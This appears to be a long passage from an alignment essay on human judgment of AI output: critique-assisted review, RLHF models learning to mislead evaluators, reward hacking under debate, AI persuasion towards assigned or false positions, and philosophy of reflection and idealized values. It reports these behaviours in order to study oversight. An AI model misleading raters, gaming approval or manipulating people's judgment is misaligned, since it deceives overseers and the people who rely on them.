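A critique can help someone find a mistake without telling them what to conclude. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review code written by ChatGPT, after other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

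CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to write critiques, caught substantially more bugs than reviewers working alone, even though it had no list of them. Reviewers who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than they did without it. They caught about as many bugs as the model by itself and reported fewer imaginary ones. So people contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms and rarely added problems that the model had missed. The researchers warn that an imaginary bug can also cause a reviewer to make a mistake.

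In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and varied what they could see of an AI fact-checker's work. People could also use the web. Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI, which had a search engine, was right 87.7% of the time, while people without AI help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a later group of people without AI help.

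On these difficult sentences, people who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected reached 73.3% accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the verdict was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, similar to a one-round debate, did not help either. The best combination of AI and human judgments accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence, reaching 91.3% accuracy on the full set.

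The benefit disappeared with more practice. Unaided people then reached 82.7% on the full set, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Showing people the verdict, reasoning and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help. Jain and colleagues therefore think developers will have to keep changing the assistance as people improve. For plausibility ratings, their results favour showing raters the passages that bear on a claim and hiding the assistant's opinion, at least until somebody has tested the raters with and without that opinion.

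### Learning from AlphaZero and Go programs

In chess and Go, researchers can examine whether people learn to consider ideas they used to ignore. A strong player looks closely at only a few of the legal moves in a position. The player's sense of which moves deserve attention is a kind of prior, and superhuman programs have given players a reason to revise it.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrate each one. The grandmasters became better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has some knowledge that people lacked but can learn.

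The result supports the hope that people can add unfamiliar ideas to their own judgment instead of deferring to a machine. But it covers only four exceptional players and the concepts that the researchers managed to extract. The study did not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge grandmasters could not learn, or test whether less expert players would benefit.

Evidence from Go covers many more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It uses a superhuman program to compare a player's chance of winning after each actual move with the chance after the program's alternatives. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also tried previously unseen moves more often, and those moves became associated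 with better decisions.

We would expect this if professionals had been overlooking good moves because they seemed wrong. But the study is observational, so it can't rule out other causes, and players could have memorized a program's recommendations without understanding them. The study also uses the program to measure the quality of moves, so imitating a similar program will tend to raise a player's score. Still, Go players can test a strange move by playing it and seeing who wins, while people who adopt an unfamiliar claim about a question in D* may never get such feedback.

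### Training for approval

Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and this can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that score well on an automatic stand-in for human approval. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about stories and one to write programs, and had people evaluate answers from before and after training.

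Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers. They could consult the text but had only three minutes to decide. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more when they were right.

| Task and stand-in for approval | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
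|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings from judges of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, preferences of ordinary chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers barely rose in any of the three cases. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on judges' ratings, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

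These evaluators might have done better with more time, and the models had only 7 billion parameters, far fewer than current systems. But nobody told the models to deceive, and developers who need many plausibility ratings will probably also hurry their raters. The search for Z creates a similar pressure because it looks for the text that scores highest with a model of human ratings. The likelihood can't correct this for claims that matter only in D*, so the search could favour a false claim because it sounds convincing.

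Adding an opponent during training may reduce the problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes one experiment in which an AI judge supplied the feedback. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under 50 words. Its verdicts stayed more accurate as training continued if an opponent replied to the first debater, and were more accurate still if the first debater could then respond. The trained system's own answers were also better with the opponent's reply, and best with both additions. In preliminary tests with a normal judge, the first debater's extra response gave no advantage. These results support debate over one-sided approval, but they don't show whether human judges would stay as accurate under the same pressure.

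### Persuasion towards the truth and towards an assigned side

AI systems can also change people's minds on questions with no agreed answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

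Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an elite debater raised agreement by 8.3 points, and a conversation with an AI system raised it by 4.6 points more than that. Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters, which suggests that the advantage came from giving people more information. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

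The elite debaters voted on which policy positions to use, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. The persuader then had to move people towards the given position, whether or not it was right. An AI that can convert nearly half of the opponents of one policy could presumably also convert some opponents of the reverse policy, though perhaps fewer, since the debaters picked positions that seemed easy to defend. So when a person changes their mind after talking to an AI, that alone isn't evidence that they are closer to the truth. To know that, we have to compare how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones, as *a* and *b* let us do for a consultant.

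*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares how persuasive AI systems are when they argue for the truth and when they argue for a falsehood. They were equally persuasive in both cases when people had little confidence in their answers. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also gave AI systems a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and the researchers suggest that this advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive.

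In the experiment with unread stories, by contrast, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. But those judges heard both sides and could trust the marked quotations, so a debater defending the wrong answer had to contend with real passages from the story. A single persuasive assistant doesn't face that constraint. Adding an opponent may not be enough if the subject has nothing like a verified quotation, or if the opponent can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Developers who want persuasion to favour the truth will need evidence that a dishonest system can't fake, which may not exist for some questions in D*.

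### Questions whose answers somebody knows

Researchers can measure accuracy in these experiments only because somebody already knows the answers. When developers use the results to choose a procedure for questions that nobody can answer, they generalize from one set of questions to another, much as a network does from D to D*. Debate could work on stories and medical claims because the truth about them is easy to put into words, and fail on questions where it is hard to put into words. Researchers couldn't detect that failure from the results on known questions.

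The answer keys also come from people. If experts share a mistake, a procedure will count as accurate when it leads judges to that mistake and as a failure when it leads them away. An ordinary person could understand nearly all the correct answers once somebody pointed out the evidence. The chess study went furthest beyond existing human concepts, but its researchers still selected ideas they could show on a board. None of these experiments required a judge to recognize a diamond in an unfamiliar description of the world. They also used only a few rounds of help, so they can't show whether people are above the threshold at which assistance could keep extending their reasoning.

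The larger gap for imitative generalization is that these judges rated individual conclusions. A judge who correctly decides that a character in a story is lying has not judged whether a library of claims is consistent, or how likely the whole library is to be true. The judge may also have reached the right answer for a bad reason. That matters little for one question, but it matters a great deal if the reason becomes part of Z and affects every answer in D*.

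A closer test would use a simulated world whose rules the designers know and the participants don't. Assisted and unaided participants could compare long descriptions of that world that fit the same data. The designers could then check whether the preferred descriptions led to better predictions under new conditions. Participants would at least be judging something like Z, though the designers could include only rules they understood.

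## When should judgment after reflection replace unaided judgment?

A person who reads an AI system's arguments and changes their mind has made two judgments on the same question. The later one draws on more information, but the persuasion experiments show that people can also come to believe falsehoods. Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which someone knows what they will believe tomorrow and has to decide what to believe today.

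### Treating a future self as an expert

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer in 1984, the reflection principle. Let P₀(A) be the probability a person now gives to a claim A, and P₁(A) the probability they will give it later. The principle requires that

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x.

Someone who is sure that tomorrow they will think a plan 80% likely to be safe should think so today. If they don't know what they will conclude, their probability today should be the average of the probabilities they might reach, weighted by how likely they are to reach each one. For example, if they are equally likely to end up at 80% or 20%, their probability today should be 50%.

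The principle is attractive because a future self normally knows everything the present self knows and more. It also limits people's ability to protect a belief on the grounds that the evidence against it hasn't arrived yet. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a discovery but knows that most scientists in her position come to have justified doubts within three months. Briggs argues that if she expects the later evidence to be true and not misleading, she should lower her confidence now, before the doubts arrive.

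Van Fraassen defended the principle with a series of bets. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow she will consider a plan 80% likely to be safe. But today she would consider it only 50% likely to be safe, even if she learned that she would reach 80%. A bookmaker gives her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the plan is safe, and they agree to cancel the sale if she doesn't reach 80%. He also bets her 15 cents, at even odds, that she won't reach it. If she does, he sells the ticket back to her for 80 cents, so he gains 30 cents on the ticket and loses 15 on the side bet. If she doesn't, he wins the side bet. She considers every trade fair when she makes it, but she loses 15 cents either way.

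### Drugs, forgotten dinners and a persuasive magician

A person may have good reason to distrust an opinion she will hold later. In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. Under the reflection principle, someone who knows she is about to take the drug should already be 99% confident that she can fly.

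Briggs collects other examples. In one from William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget what he had for dinner and remember only that he eats spaghetti 10% of the time. He shouldn't lower his confidence that he is eating spaghetti to 10% now. In another, from Patrick Maher, a magician is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment.

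Briggs keeps the reflection principle for people who are certain of two things about their future selves. They must be certain that they will update by conditionalization, meaning that once they learn some evidence, they will give each claim the probability they now give it supposing that evidence is true. They must also be certain that whatever they take as evidence will be true. Briggs proves that, under some idealizing assumptions, the principle then follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The man who forgets his dinner fails the updating condition, and so does anyone who will believe Persi completely.

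Since hardly anyone can be certain of either condition, Briggs adds a correction:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = x) = x − Dₓ.

Here Dₓ is how much the person now expects x to exceed the probability that their future evidence will support. If Persi reports heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. The report therefore supports a probability of 0.95 for heads, but you will assign it a probability of 1. The correction is 0.05, so if you learn today that you will be certain of heads, your probability today should be 0.95. In the drug case, the correction removes the whole effect, because confidence after taking the drug is unrelated to whether a person can fly.

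The correction can be close to zero even for people who make many mistakes, if they expect to overestimate the evidence about as much as they underestimate it. That expectation is reasonable for someone thinking alone on an ordinary day, but not for someone listening to an assistant that argues for one side.

These exceptions also weaken the betting argument. Briggs thinks the bets against the woman reveal self-doubt rather than inconsistent beliefs, and a person can have good evidence for self-doubt. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) shows that, without doubtful assumptions of infallibility, someone who violates the reflection principle but updates by conditionalization doesn't face a sure loss, although someone who updates in any other way still does.

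### How much an endorsement is worth

For a yes-or-no endorsement, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability. Suppose a person thinks a plan has a 0.3 chance of being safe, and expects to endorse 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones after reflection. Of 1,000 such plans, 300 are safe and the person endorses 270 of them. The other 700 are unsafe and the person endorses 140 of them. An endorsed plan is therefore safe with probability 270/410, or about 0.66. If reflection leads the person to endorse 90% of the unsafe plans as well, the probability is 270/900, or still 0.3, so the endorsement provides no evidence about whether the plan is safe.

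The person may feel equally sure in both cases. If they finish reflecting 95% confident that the plan is safe, Briggs's correction is 0.29 in the first case and 0.65 in the second.

In general, if E is the endorsement,

odds of safety after E = odds before × P(E | safe) / P(E | unsafe).

So a person should defer to reflection to the extent that they expect it to lead them to endorse true claims more often than false ones. The table starts from 0.3 each time:

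| Safe plans endorsed | Unsafe plans endorsed | Probability of safety if endorsed | If not endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.22 | 0.63 |

In the 55% row, the person thinks their assistant is equally likely to be the reliable one in the top row or the useless one below. This doubt removes more than two thirds of the increase that an endorsement would otherwise bring. In the bottom row, the assistant argues harder for unsafe plans, so its endorsement is evidence that the plan is unsafe.

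Suppose an assistant can try up to ten different arguments for the same plan, stopping when one wins approval. If each argument has an independent 20% chance of winning approval for an unsafe plan, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Nearly every safe plan is approved too, so approval raises the probability that a plan is safe only from 0.30 to 0.32. A developer who measured the 20% rate with one argument per plan would greatly underestimate how often this assistant gets unsafe plans approved.

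### Is it always worth reflecting?

A person who can calculate what an endorsement is worth might think more reflection can't hurt. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

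Suppose carrying out a safe plan is worth 10, carrying out an unsafe one is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without reflection, going ahead is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10, or −4, so the person does nothing. If after reflection they endorse 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones, they can carry out the plan only when they endorse it, which is worth 0.27 × 10 − 0.14 × 10, or 1.3 on average. If they endorse 90% of both, an endorsement leaves the probability that the plan is safe at 0.3, so they do nothing and get 0, the same as without reflection.

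The general proof compares two ways of choosing. If h is a possible state of the world, e a possible piece of evidence, a an available act and u(a, h) the value of the act in that state, then

Σₑ maxₐ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ Σₕ P(h, e) u(a, h).

On the right, the person picks one act before seeing the evidence and can't change it, while on the left they pick the best act for each piece of evidence. Seeing the evidence first can't make them do worse on average, because they could still pick the same act every time.

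Ahmed and Salow set out the conditions in *Don't Look Now*. The evidence must be free, including in time and missed opportunities, and getting it must not affect whatever determines whether the act succeeds. For example, a bank that publicly asks whether it is about to fail may start the run that ruins it. The person must maximize expected utility and know that they will update by conditionalization. The possible pieces of evidence must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the result to people who are uncertain about what they have learned, provided they update by a suitable rule.

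The partition condition can fail even when nobody is trying to mislead. Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. Someone who glances at it when the hand is at 53 can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the glance makes an even number more likely when the true number is odd. The reverse happens when the true number is even. If a bet on either odd or even costs 60 cents and pays $1, someone who doesn't look won't bet, but someone who looks will buy the losing bet every time. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that this description of what people learn from a glance is controversial, but it isn't obviously wrong.

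For AI assistance, the updating condition matters more. When reflection leads people to endorse 90% of both safe and unsafe plans, a person who has just endorsed a plan believes it is safe and carries it out, instead of returning to the prior probability of 0.3. Before the conversation, the expected value of this policy is 0.27 × 10 − 0.63 × 10, or −3.6. It can therefore be rational to turn down a free conversation with a persuasive assistant, though someone who could listen and still return to 0.3 afterwards wouldn't need to.

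Even a correctly discounted endorsement may not be enough to act on. With the 90% and 20% rates, going ahead after an endorsement is worthwhile only if the loss from an unsafe plan is less than about 1.9 times the gain from a safe one. If the loss from an unsafe plan is 20 instead of 10, the person should do nothing, even though the plan is probably safe.

### Delegating to future selves

In their report on latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues propose using the judgment of people who have had longer to reflect to direct a powerful AI. A person today can't evaluate the distant future, but can compare possible versions of themselves tomorrow and choose one to trust. That version chooses the next, and so on. The AI predicts what the last person in the chain would think of an action, and in the meantime it keeps people safe and preserves their options.

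Small errors could accumulate along the chain. If the chance of a lasting mistake were 1 in 1,000 each day, the chance of getting through five years without one would be about 16%. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk essentially unavoidable, since people who live without AI also depend on a long series of daily choices about who to become. But they recognize that the risk is different with AI, because an AI, possibly somebody else's, may be searching for ways to push the chain in a particular direction.

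Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement to bring this about. Five years after watching it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends their time making them, without ever having noticed anything wrong. They would endorse the outcome after reflection, so an AI that relied on their endorsement would have no reason to warn them about the advertisement. The questions the researchers hope to get answered wouldn't expose the advertisement's influence either. A person can ask whether they will have eaten or been shot by tomorrow, but the answers won't distinguish random events from a plan that works in ways people don't understand.

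Their proposed defence is to average over the selves the person might have become. Before watching any advertisement, the person had no strong preference between this one and many others, so the selves who would have watched each one looked equally good. If there are 1,000 such advertisements and only this one produces a paperclip enthusiast, average approval of the paperclip outcome is 0.1%. The person doesn't have to know how the manipulation worked, or even that it happened. The method relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless somebody carefully selects for it.

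To calculate the average, an AI has to predict what would have happened if other people, including adversaries, had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues aren't sure that an AI could make such predictions. They call the idea their best guess and say that many complications remain to be resolved.

Averaging could also suppress good arguments, because these can be rare too. If 1,000 copies of a mathematician each read a different unfamiliar paper, and only one of the papers disproves the unit distance conjecture, almost all of the copies would still believe the conjecture. A mathematician who knew in advance that one paper had a checked proof would prefer to trust the copy who read it rather than average all the copies' views. But people can't always recognize in advance which arguments are worth hearing.

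Christiano and colleagues themselves describe another failure. Suppose that people stay sane only in roughly the atmosphere they are used to, and that a slightly different mixture or pressure slowly deranges them, too subtly for an outside observer to notice. Most possible atmospheres would have this effect. If 990 of 1,000 possible selves breathe bad air, averaging favours their verdict over that of the ten sane selves. A person should trust the rare selves here but distrust the rare self in the advertisement example, and they can't tell which situation they are in by counting the selves who agree.

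Their remedy is to presume that the average is right unless there is a good argument for an exception, such as that one situation is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. They don't give the same weight to the default outcome, since it could include manipulation by someone else. An AI following this rule wouldn't need to know why the air matters. It could keep people in familiar conditions where possible, shield them from some changes, or agree with other AIs to introduce changes slowly.

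Deciding which changes are like bad air is difficult. A year of daily conversation with an AI tutor would be unlike anything in human history, but it might also be the best education anyone has had. In a similar example from Briggs, an agnostic is considering a doctoral programme where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. She should defer to her future self if she thinks the programme would teach her to notice evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks it would ruin her standards. She has to use her current standards to decide which it would do.

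### Reasons to keep the unaided judgment

Unaided judgment takes less time and effort than reflection. In the earlier example, reflection was worth 1.3 on average, so a person should skip it if the burden of experts' time or delay is greater than that.

Unaided judgment is also harder to steer. If someone records a judgment before talking to an assistant, the conversation can't have influenced it. This protection is only partial because earlier advertisements may have shaped the person's first impressions, and the SmartVault's search selects plans whose predicted video looks good at a glance.

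A third advantage of unaided judgment is that it can help people resist a bad argument even when they can't find the flaw. Suppose a person gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, then hears an argument for it and can't find anything wrong. If AI systems can produce such an argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the probability rises only to about 3%. The person can reasonably admit that they can't answer the argument and still reject its conclusion. They shouldn't do this with every argument, though. If only one false claim in 1,000 came with an argument this good, the same calculation would give about 90%. This is why mathematicians were right to give up the unit distance conjecture once experts had checked the disproof, though they would have been right to keep believing it if all they had was a long, confidently written text.

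The warning is worth little where people lack relevant experience, as with fast electrons, because the correct theory would make them just as uneasy.

### Combining the two judgments

Developers don't have to choose one judgment and discard the other. They could require both to agree before anyone acts. Suppose that people without help approve 70% of safe plans and 30% of unsafe ones, and that their errors before and after reflection are independent once we know whether the plan is safe. Of the same 1,000 plans, each rule would let these through:

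| Rule for going ahead | If reflection leads people to approve 20% of unsafe plans | If it leads them to approve 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided approval | 210 safe, 210 unsafe | 210 safe, 210 unsafe |
| Approval after reflection | 270 safe, 140 unsafe | 270 safe, 630 unsafe |
| Both | 189 safe, 42 unsafe | 189 safe, 189 unsafe |

Requiring agreement lets the fewest unsafe plans through, whether or not the assistance is any good. But it blocks 111 of the 300 safe plans, compared with 30 when people rely on reflection alone. Blocking that many may be reasonable when an unsafe plan could be catastrophic. It is a bad rule for science, where requiring agreement would exclude every discovery that seems absurd at first. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe.

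The benefit also depends on the errors being independent. If people approve unsafe plans after reflection only when those plans already looked good to them, the rule lets through 140 unsafe plans in the middle column, as many as reflection alone. A search for plans that look good at a glance would tend to produce this overlap.

A less strict rule allows only reversible actions when the two judgments differ. People would reject a plan that both judgments reject, carry out one that both approve, and try the rest on a small scale. With the rates in the middle column, the judgments would differ on about 37% of plans. If the assistant became so persuasive that people approved 90% of unsafe plans, the judgments would differ on about 56%. Developers who recorded both judgments could notice this increase without knowing which plans were safe. It would be a reason to investigate but not proof of manipulation,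 since an honest assistant working in an unfamiliar subject could also cause it.

A trial helps only if the harm becomes visible while someone can still stop it and still wants to. A plan that tampers with the vault's camera fails this test because the video looks perfect throughout. The paperclip advertisement fails it because after five years the person doesn't want to go back. Ulysses dealt with a similar problem by having his crew tie him to the mast and telling them in advance to ignore his orders. Christiano and colleagues want the person who evaluates a possible future to be separate from the people living in it, so that an AI can't improve its score by making those people easy to please. Developers could likewise let somebody who hasn't spoken to the assistant stop a trial. That person would be harder to manipulate, but might stop a good plan because they lacked the information that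 persuaded everyone else.

In imitative generalization, raters could judge how plausible a statement is before and after seeing an assistant's evidence, and developers could send statements whose ratings changed a lot to other raters. This works for statements a person can understand without help. If Z is the size of a library of several thousand books, nobody can judge all of it unaided, so people could compare the two judgments only on samples, which can miss contradictions between books.

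## What if different ways of reflecting end in different verdicts?

"What a person would endorse on reflection" has no definite answer until someone decides whose judgment counts, what information that person gets and in what order, and when the reflection stops. Developers who ask raters to reflect before judging a statement may mistakenly assume that reflection leads to one answer.

The order of the evidence makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian, because the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order, but it can matter a great deal to people, since what they learn early affects what they look for later. Suppose someone starts with one argument on each side of a question. Each day they pick one of the arguments they know at random, follow it up, and find another argument for the same side. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share of arguments on one side eventually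 settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Two copies of the same person would end up more than 20 percentage points apart 64% of the time, and both could truthfully report that further reading no longer changed their minds. Because of this path dependence, a stable verdict may still depend on which arguments the person happened to follow up first.

### Two careful chemists with the same data

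People can also disagree when they have all the same evidence and reason well. Suppose two chemists want to know how much product an unfamiliar reaction will yield with 30 grams of catalyst. They have 100 measurements, spread evenly between 0 and 10 grams, each with a random error of about 0.25 kilograms. No theory tells them what shape to expect. With x for the grams of catalyst, the best straight line and the best simple curve through the data are

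Line: 2.1 + 0.2x

Curve: 2 + 0.26x − 0.006x².

Between 0 and 10 grams, the two formulas' predictions never differ by more than 0.1 kilograms. The curve fits slightly better, with a log-likelihood 1.6 points higher, but it needs one more number. One chemist follows the Akaike information criterion and deducts 1 point for each number in a formula. The other follows the Bayesian information criterion and deducts half the natural logarithm of the measurement count for each number, which is 2.3 points here. So the first chemist prefers the curve, which predicts 4.4 kilograms at 30 grams, and the second prefers the line, which predicts 8.1.

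Statisticians use both criteria. Akaike's is meant to pick formulas that predict new data of the same kind well, while the Bayesian one is an approximate way to find which formula is more probable under a vague prior. Each chemist could study the case for the other's rule and still keep their own.

Imitative generalization would inherit this disagreement. If half the raters think like one chemist and half like the other, a network that learns their average deduction will subtract about 1.65 points for the extra number and choose the line. If 60% of the raters follow Akaike, the average deduction is about 1.52 points and the network will choose the curve. The answer on D* would then depend on whom the developer hired, even though every rater had reflected carefully.

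The chemists can at least settle the matter with a single measurement at 30 grams, where the formulas' predictions differ by 3.7 kilograms, about 15 times the random error. More measurements below 10 grams would also help, because these formulas, unlike the husky rules, aren't exactly tied on D. If the curve is right, 1,000 measurements would favour it by about 16 points, far more than either chemist deducts.

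When two ways of reflecting disagree about facts, a developer can calculate a minimum for their error rates without knowing the correct answers. If they give different answers to 30% of a set of factual questions, their error rates must add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 15%. Agreement is less informative, because both may lead to the same mistake.

Carlsmith raises the moral version of the chemists' dispute in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). People who seek a reflective equilibrium have to decide how much a principle's simplicity counts against its fit with their intuitions. Suppose a simple principle fits 90 of someone's 100 firmest moral judgments, and a complicated one fits 97. The two principles might give different answers about whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical digital minds. Carlsmith considers a suggestion from a discussion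 with Nick Beckstead, that people should borrow the balance that works in subjects where they can check the answers. But if simplicity is a virtue in physics because the truth about physics is often simple, he sees no reason to favor it in a subject with no independent truth. Such a subject has no equivalent of the chemists' measurement at 30 grams.

### Can an informed self speak for the original person?

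Philosophers have tried to define what is good by the approval of someone better informed than we are. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral claims as claims about how an observer would react if they knew all the non-moral facts, imagined them vividly, and were impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Later philosophers replaced this generic observer with an improved version of the person concerned. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information.

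Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) separates what the informed self wants for itself from what it wants for the original person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, so clear fluids are good for him. Accounts like this are known as ideal-advisor theories.

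David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubted that one self could know all the lives it has to compare. Part of growing up Amish may be not knowing what other lives are like, and an adviser who has already lived many of those lives can't experience Amish life that way. She could avoid this problem by forgetting each life before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories at once, and it is unclear what outlook she should use to compare them. Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, added that someone with all this information might have a very different character from the original person. The original person could then reasonably ask why this other person's preferences should count as advice.

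Both objections are weaker for factual priors. Predicting how a protein folds doesn't require knowing what any experience is like, and many people can divide the evidence among themselves. We can also come to trust a forecaster whose mind is nothing like ours if its predictions turn out to be right. However, a rater who has to judge a library-sized Z faces a problem like Sobel's, because no single person can hold all of it in mind. And a good record on questions people can check may not extend to the hardest questions in D*.

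In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why a calm, informed self should have more authority than an angry, ignorant one. If people want to know the time, they have an obvious reason to prefer someone with a good watch, whose judgment is more likely to match the actual time. Philosophers who think informed approval is what makes something good can't give this reason. On their view there is no independent fact for the approval to match, so they need some other explanation.

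The obvious reason for relying on reflection holds for factual priors, because reflection can bring people closer to the facts. Enoch's challenge therefore applies mainly to the values part of alignment, where the constitutive claim was most plausible.

### Carlsmith's search for the right process

Carlsmith was sympathetic to a view he calls idealizing subjectivism, which is close to Railton's and holds that things are valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value them. His difficulty with it is that people's values are a tangle of conflicting desires and intuitions. If a robot's programmers have written down its goal, we can make the robot smarter and check whether its goal has changed. But idealizing a person has to produce a coherent set of values in the first place, so we can't test the process by checking whether it preserved them.

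Giving the idealized self full information would remove ordinary mistakes, like that of Carlsmith's imagined man who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. But a being that knew everything would be nothing like a well-read person. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. This self can't explain the appeal, except to say that what happens there is a bit like happiness and that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Yet it insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether this being has seen something precious or has lost touch with anything he cares about.

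Full information also leaves open how to resolve conflicts between desires and which experiences count as learning. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may regard it as brainwashing, even though she knows she would call it a revelation after reading it.

A person could choose the process of reflection they currently favour. But people can be torn about methods too, and some would choose a process that fixed their beliefs before they had learned much. Asking which process an idealized self would favour is circular, and many bad processes would produce a self who favours them. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap", because someone who brainwashes a person into loving paperclips can also make that person grateful for the brainwashing.

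He likewise finds no natural place to stop reflecting, because each process could contain an error that a longer one would remove. If ten copies of him could think for a thousand years, with further copies checking each step, he would still wonder why there weren't a hundred copies, or a billion years.

Factual inquiry has milder versions of these problems. A fortune-teller can use tea leaves to judge whether tea leaves are reliable, but she also uses them to predict other things, and those predictions can fail. Scientists can stop checking when another check is likely to take more effort than it saves, but to judge that, they need some idea of how much error remains. But if a process of reflection defines the right answer, there is no error to measure until someone has chosen the process.

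In a comment on the essay, Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but thought it was a useful heuristic for people busy preventing a catastrophe. They could change in small steps, with each version of themselves approving the next, starting with one that is safe from extinction or destructive conflict. He expected this to become less useful once they had dealt with the most obvious problems. He added that even the early steps involve value judgments, because they can change the balance of power between groups or between one person's conflicting desires.

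Another commenter suggested treating idealization as a temporary theory until people understand what morality is. Carlsmith had once thought similarly, reasoning that if moral truths exist, people should reflect, because even if reflection might miss those truths, it is the best attempt people can make. But he had come to doubt that "just do your idealization procedure" describes anything definite.

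### Are people reliable reasoners in new circumstances?

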